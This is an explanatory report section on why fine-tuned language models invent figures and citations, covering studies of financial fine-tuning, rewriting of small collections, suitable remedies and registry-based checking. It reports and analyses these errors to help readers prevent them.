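Fine-tuning can encourage a model to make things up even when the training isn't meant to add facts. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) compared versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open assistant. They trained one version on 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing, and another on those examples plus 500 of financial questions and answers and 2,000 of financial arithmetic.

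Each version then summarised 240 short financial texts, 160 synthetic and 80 from companies' annual reports. Half contained no absolute amounts, though some gave percentages. Li and Liu sorted inventions into three levels by how hard they are to detect. At the first level, the summary contains an amount with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion", that is not in the source. At the second, it contains an amount without a currency, such as "3.3 billion". At the third, it makes an unsupported claim about quantities without stating an amount, for example that debt remained stable.

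| Version | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 1, where the source has no amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% | 0.8% |
| Trained on financial writing | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% | 96.7% |
| Trained on writing, questions and arithmetic | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% | 90.0% |

The last column is the most reliable, because a summary can't copy an amount from a text that has none. The original assistant stated an amount for one of these 120 texts, and the version trained on financial writing did so for 116.

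The other columns depend on an automatic detector that made mistakes. Where excerpts from real annual reports did contain amounts, the detector flagged 35% of the original assistant's summaries at the first level, although Li and Liu found that the assistant had copied the figures correctly. At the third level, the original assistant has the worst score mainly because it repeated phrases such as "remained stable" from the source. The paper's abstract also gives 98% for the version with arithmetic training, but its tables give 90.8%.

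The fine-tuned versions kept inserting the same phrases and figures. "Operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the summaries from the version trained only on financial writing, and "USD 3.3 billion" in 37%. "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the summaries from the version with arithmetic training. One source text reported that Nvidia's data centre revenue had grown by 142% in fiscal 2025 but gave no amounts. Both fine-tuned versions produced summaries that gave the company's revenue as $1.3 billion, about a hundredth of the true figure. One summary gave its growth as 13% and the other as 11%.

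Missing knowledge can't explain these errors, because the prompt contained everything a faithful summary needed. From a thousand examples, the model had evidently learned that financial summaries include revenue, growth and cash flow, and it supplied figures for them whether or not the source did. On a five-point scale, the training raised the score for extracting key points from 3.8 to 4.9 but lowered the score for summaries from 4.7 to 1.6, so a bank that tested only extraction would have concluded that the training had worked.

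Li and Liu also conclude that arithmetic training made invention worse, but the evidence for this is weaker. On texts without amounts, the version with arithmetic training invented slightly less often than the one without it. To rule out the effect of more training data, they trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone, and its first-level rate was 64.6%. However, that version got stuck repeating a single sentence on every synthetic text they inspected, so it had little opportunity to invent anything. Comparing against its low rate may therefore overstate the effect of the arithmetic examples.

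The experiment used one small model from 2023 and mostly synthetic training examples, so it shows that specialised training can destroy a model's restraint, but not that it usually does. *SAGE* (2026) reports a better outcome in medicine. It generates training questions around MeSH, the controlled vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index research. The resulting model had the lowest hallucination rate of those compared on two tests, one of common medical misconceptions and one of made-up medical questions. The paper attributes this to the vocabulary, from which it says the model learned the limits of its knowledge. Neither test covers rare but real conditions, where medical training made little difference in the one comparison of models of the same size.

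### Rewriting a small collection in many forms

A law firm or hospital may have only a few hundred relevant documents, each stating its facts once. Some researchers therefore use a language model to restate a collection in many ways before training on it, so that each fact appears more often.

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) describe such a method, EntiGraph, in *Synthetic continued pretraining*. EntiGraph lists the people, places and ideas in each document, then prompts a language model to write about the connections between them. It produced 455 million tokens of text from 265 articles and books totalling 1.3 million tokens. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the generated text and asked it multiple-choice questions about the original documents.

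| Version of Llama 3 8B | Closed-book | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| Trained on the rewritten text | 56.2% | 62.6% |

Training on the rewritten text produced about 80% of the improvement that retrieval gave the original model, and combining the two produced slightly more than retrieval alone. Training on the original documents did not help, which is strong evidence that the model needed the variety of wording.

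In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model devise its own ways of studying each document. A model with 8 billion parameters trained this way correctly answered 66% of a set of SimpleQA questions drawn from Wikipedia, compared with about 16% after ordinary training on the same documents. On FinanceBench's questions about company filings, it reached 26%, compared with about 10%. The relative gain is large, but a model that correctly answers only about a quarter of questions about filings still needs to be given the relevant filing with each question.

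Rewriting documents helps a model learn only the facts already in the collection. In the earlier example of a million documents, rewriting each one ten times would reduce the singleton rate from 20% to zero. But the missing mass would stay at 20%, because one in five new documents would still concern a ruling outside the collection. A mistake by the rewriting model is also a serious risk, because the method would repeat it in many wordings and teach it as thoroughly as a fact.

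### Matching the remedy to the gap

The best remedy depends on why the training text is thin.

| Situation | Most suitable remedy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A rare fact in accessible documents | Retrieval, or rewriting for a small, stable collection in constant use | The query misses the document |
| A fact found only in private documents, such as a hospital's antibiotic rules | Retrieval from the organisation's own files | The model falls back on a national guideline |
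| A fact newer than the training text | Retrieval from a dated, maintained source | An older version ranks higher in the search |
| A thing that does not exist | Declining, after a search of a complete list | The list has gaps |
| A familiar rule in an unfamiliar case | Better reasoning and review by an expert | The model has the right rule and applies it wrongly |

Further training is a particularly poor way to handle facts that change. A publisher can replace an outdated statute in a database in minutes, and the next answer can use the new text. A model trained on the new version may still confirm the old one, as Davidson and colleagues found with invented facts. Unlike further training, retrieval also gives the reader a source to check.

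Fine-tuning is better suited to presentation, such as house style or the layout of a report. But a developer who trains a model to complete a standard form should include examples where information is missing and the correct response is to leave a field blank. Otherwise the model may learn that every field needs an entry.

### What checking against a registry can catch

A registry is an authoritative list of things that exist, such as a database of judgments, a catalogue of clinical codes or a regulator's archive of filings. Ordinary software can look up each item of an answer in a registry, so the check doesn't depend on the model's knowledge. It works best on outright fabrications, provided that it compares all the details together. A program that confirmed only the volume and page of the invented *Halvorsen v. Pruitt*, 214 S.W.3d 687, would accept it because the volume is real, so the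 program also needs to compare the parties' names with the case printed there.

Looking up a code or case in a registry can confirm that it exists, but not that it is the right one. When GPT-5.2 assigned clinical codes to a list of terms, looking up every code would have caught only a fifth of its apparent errors, because the rest were real codes. In law, an overruled judgment would pass the same check unless the registry recorded that it had been overruled, and the check can't detect that an answer left out the most important case.

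Registry checks also become less useful once a model has search, because search already prevents many of the errors these checks catch. On HalluHard's research questions, 46% of Claude Opus 4.5's hallucinated claims had a faulty reference without search, but only 24% did with it. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the share fell from 37% to 12%. Somebody has to read the cited source to find the remaining errors.

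Figures need a different check, because no registry lists every number that an analyst might correctly derive. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), a paper from the software company FlowX, describes a system that looks for an exact or approximate match for each value in the source document. It also tests whether related figures add up, then combines the results into a score and abstains if the score is below a threshold. But such a system could still accept the toolmaker's operating margin of 10.0%, which was calculated correctly from the wrong year's figures.

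A failed lookup doesn't prove that the model invented the source either. An unpublished trial-court ruling may be missing from every database, and SourceVerify, the service that checked scholarly references for Smith and colleagues, sometimes marked real papers as fabricated because the citation contained an error. If the system responds to a failed lookup by having the model try again until a citation passes, the model may cite a real case that has nothing to do with the claim, which is harder to spot than an invented one.
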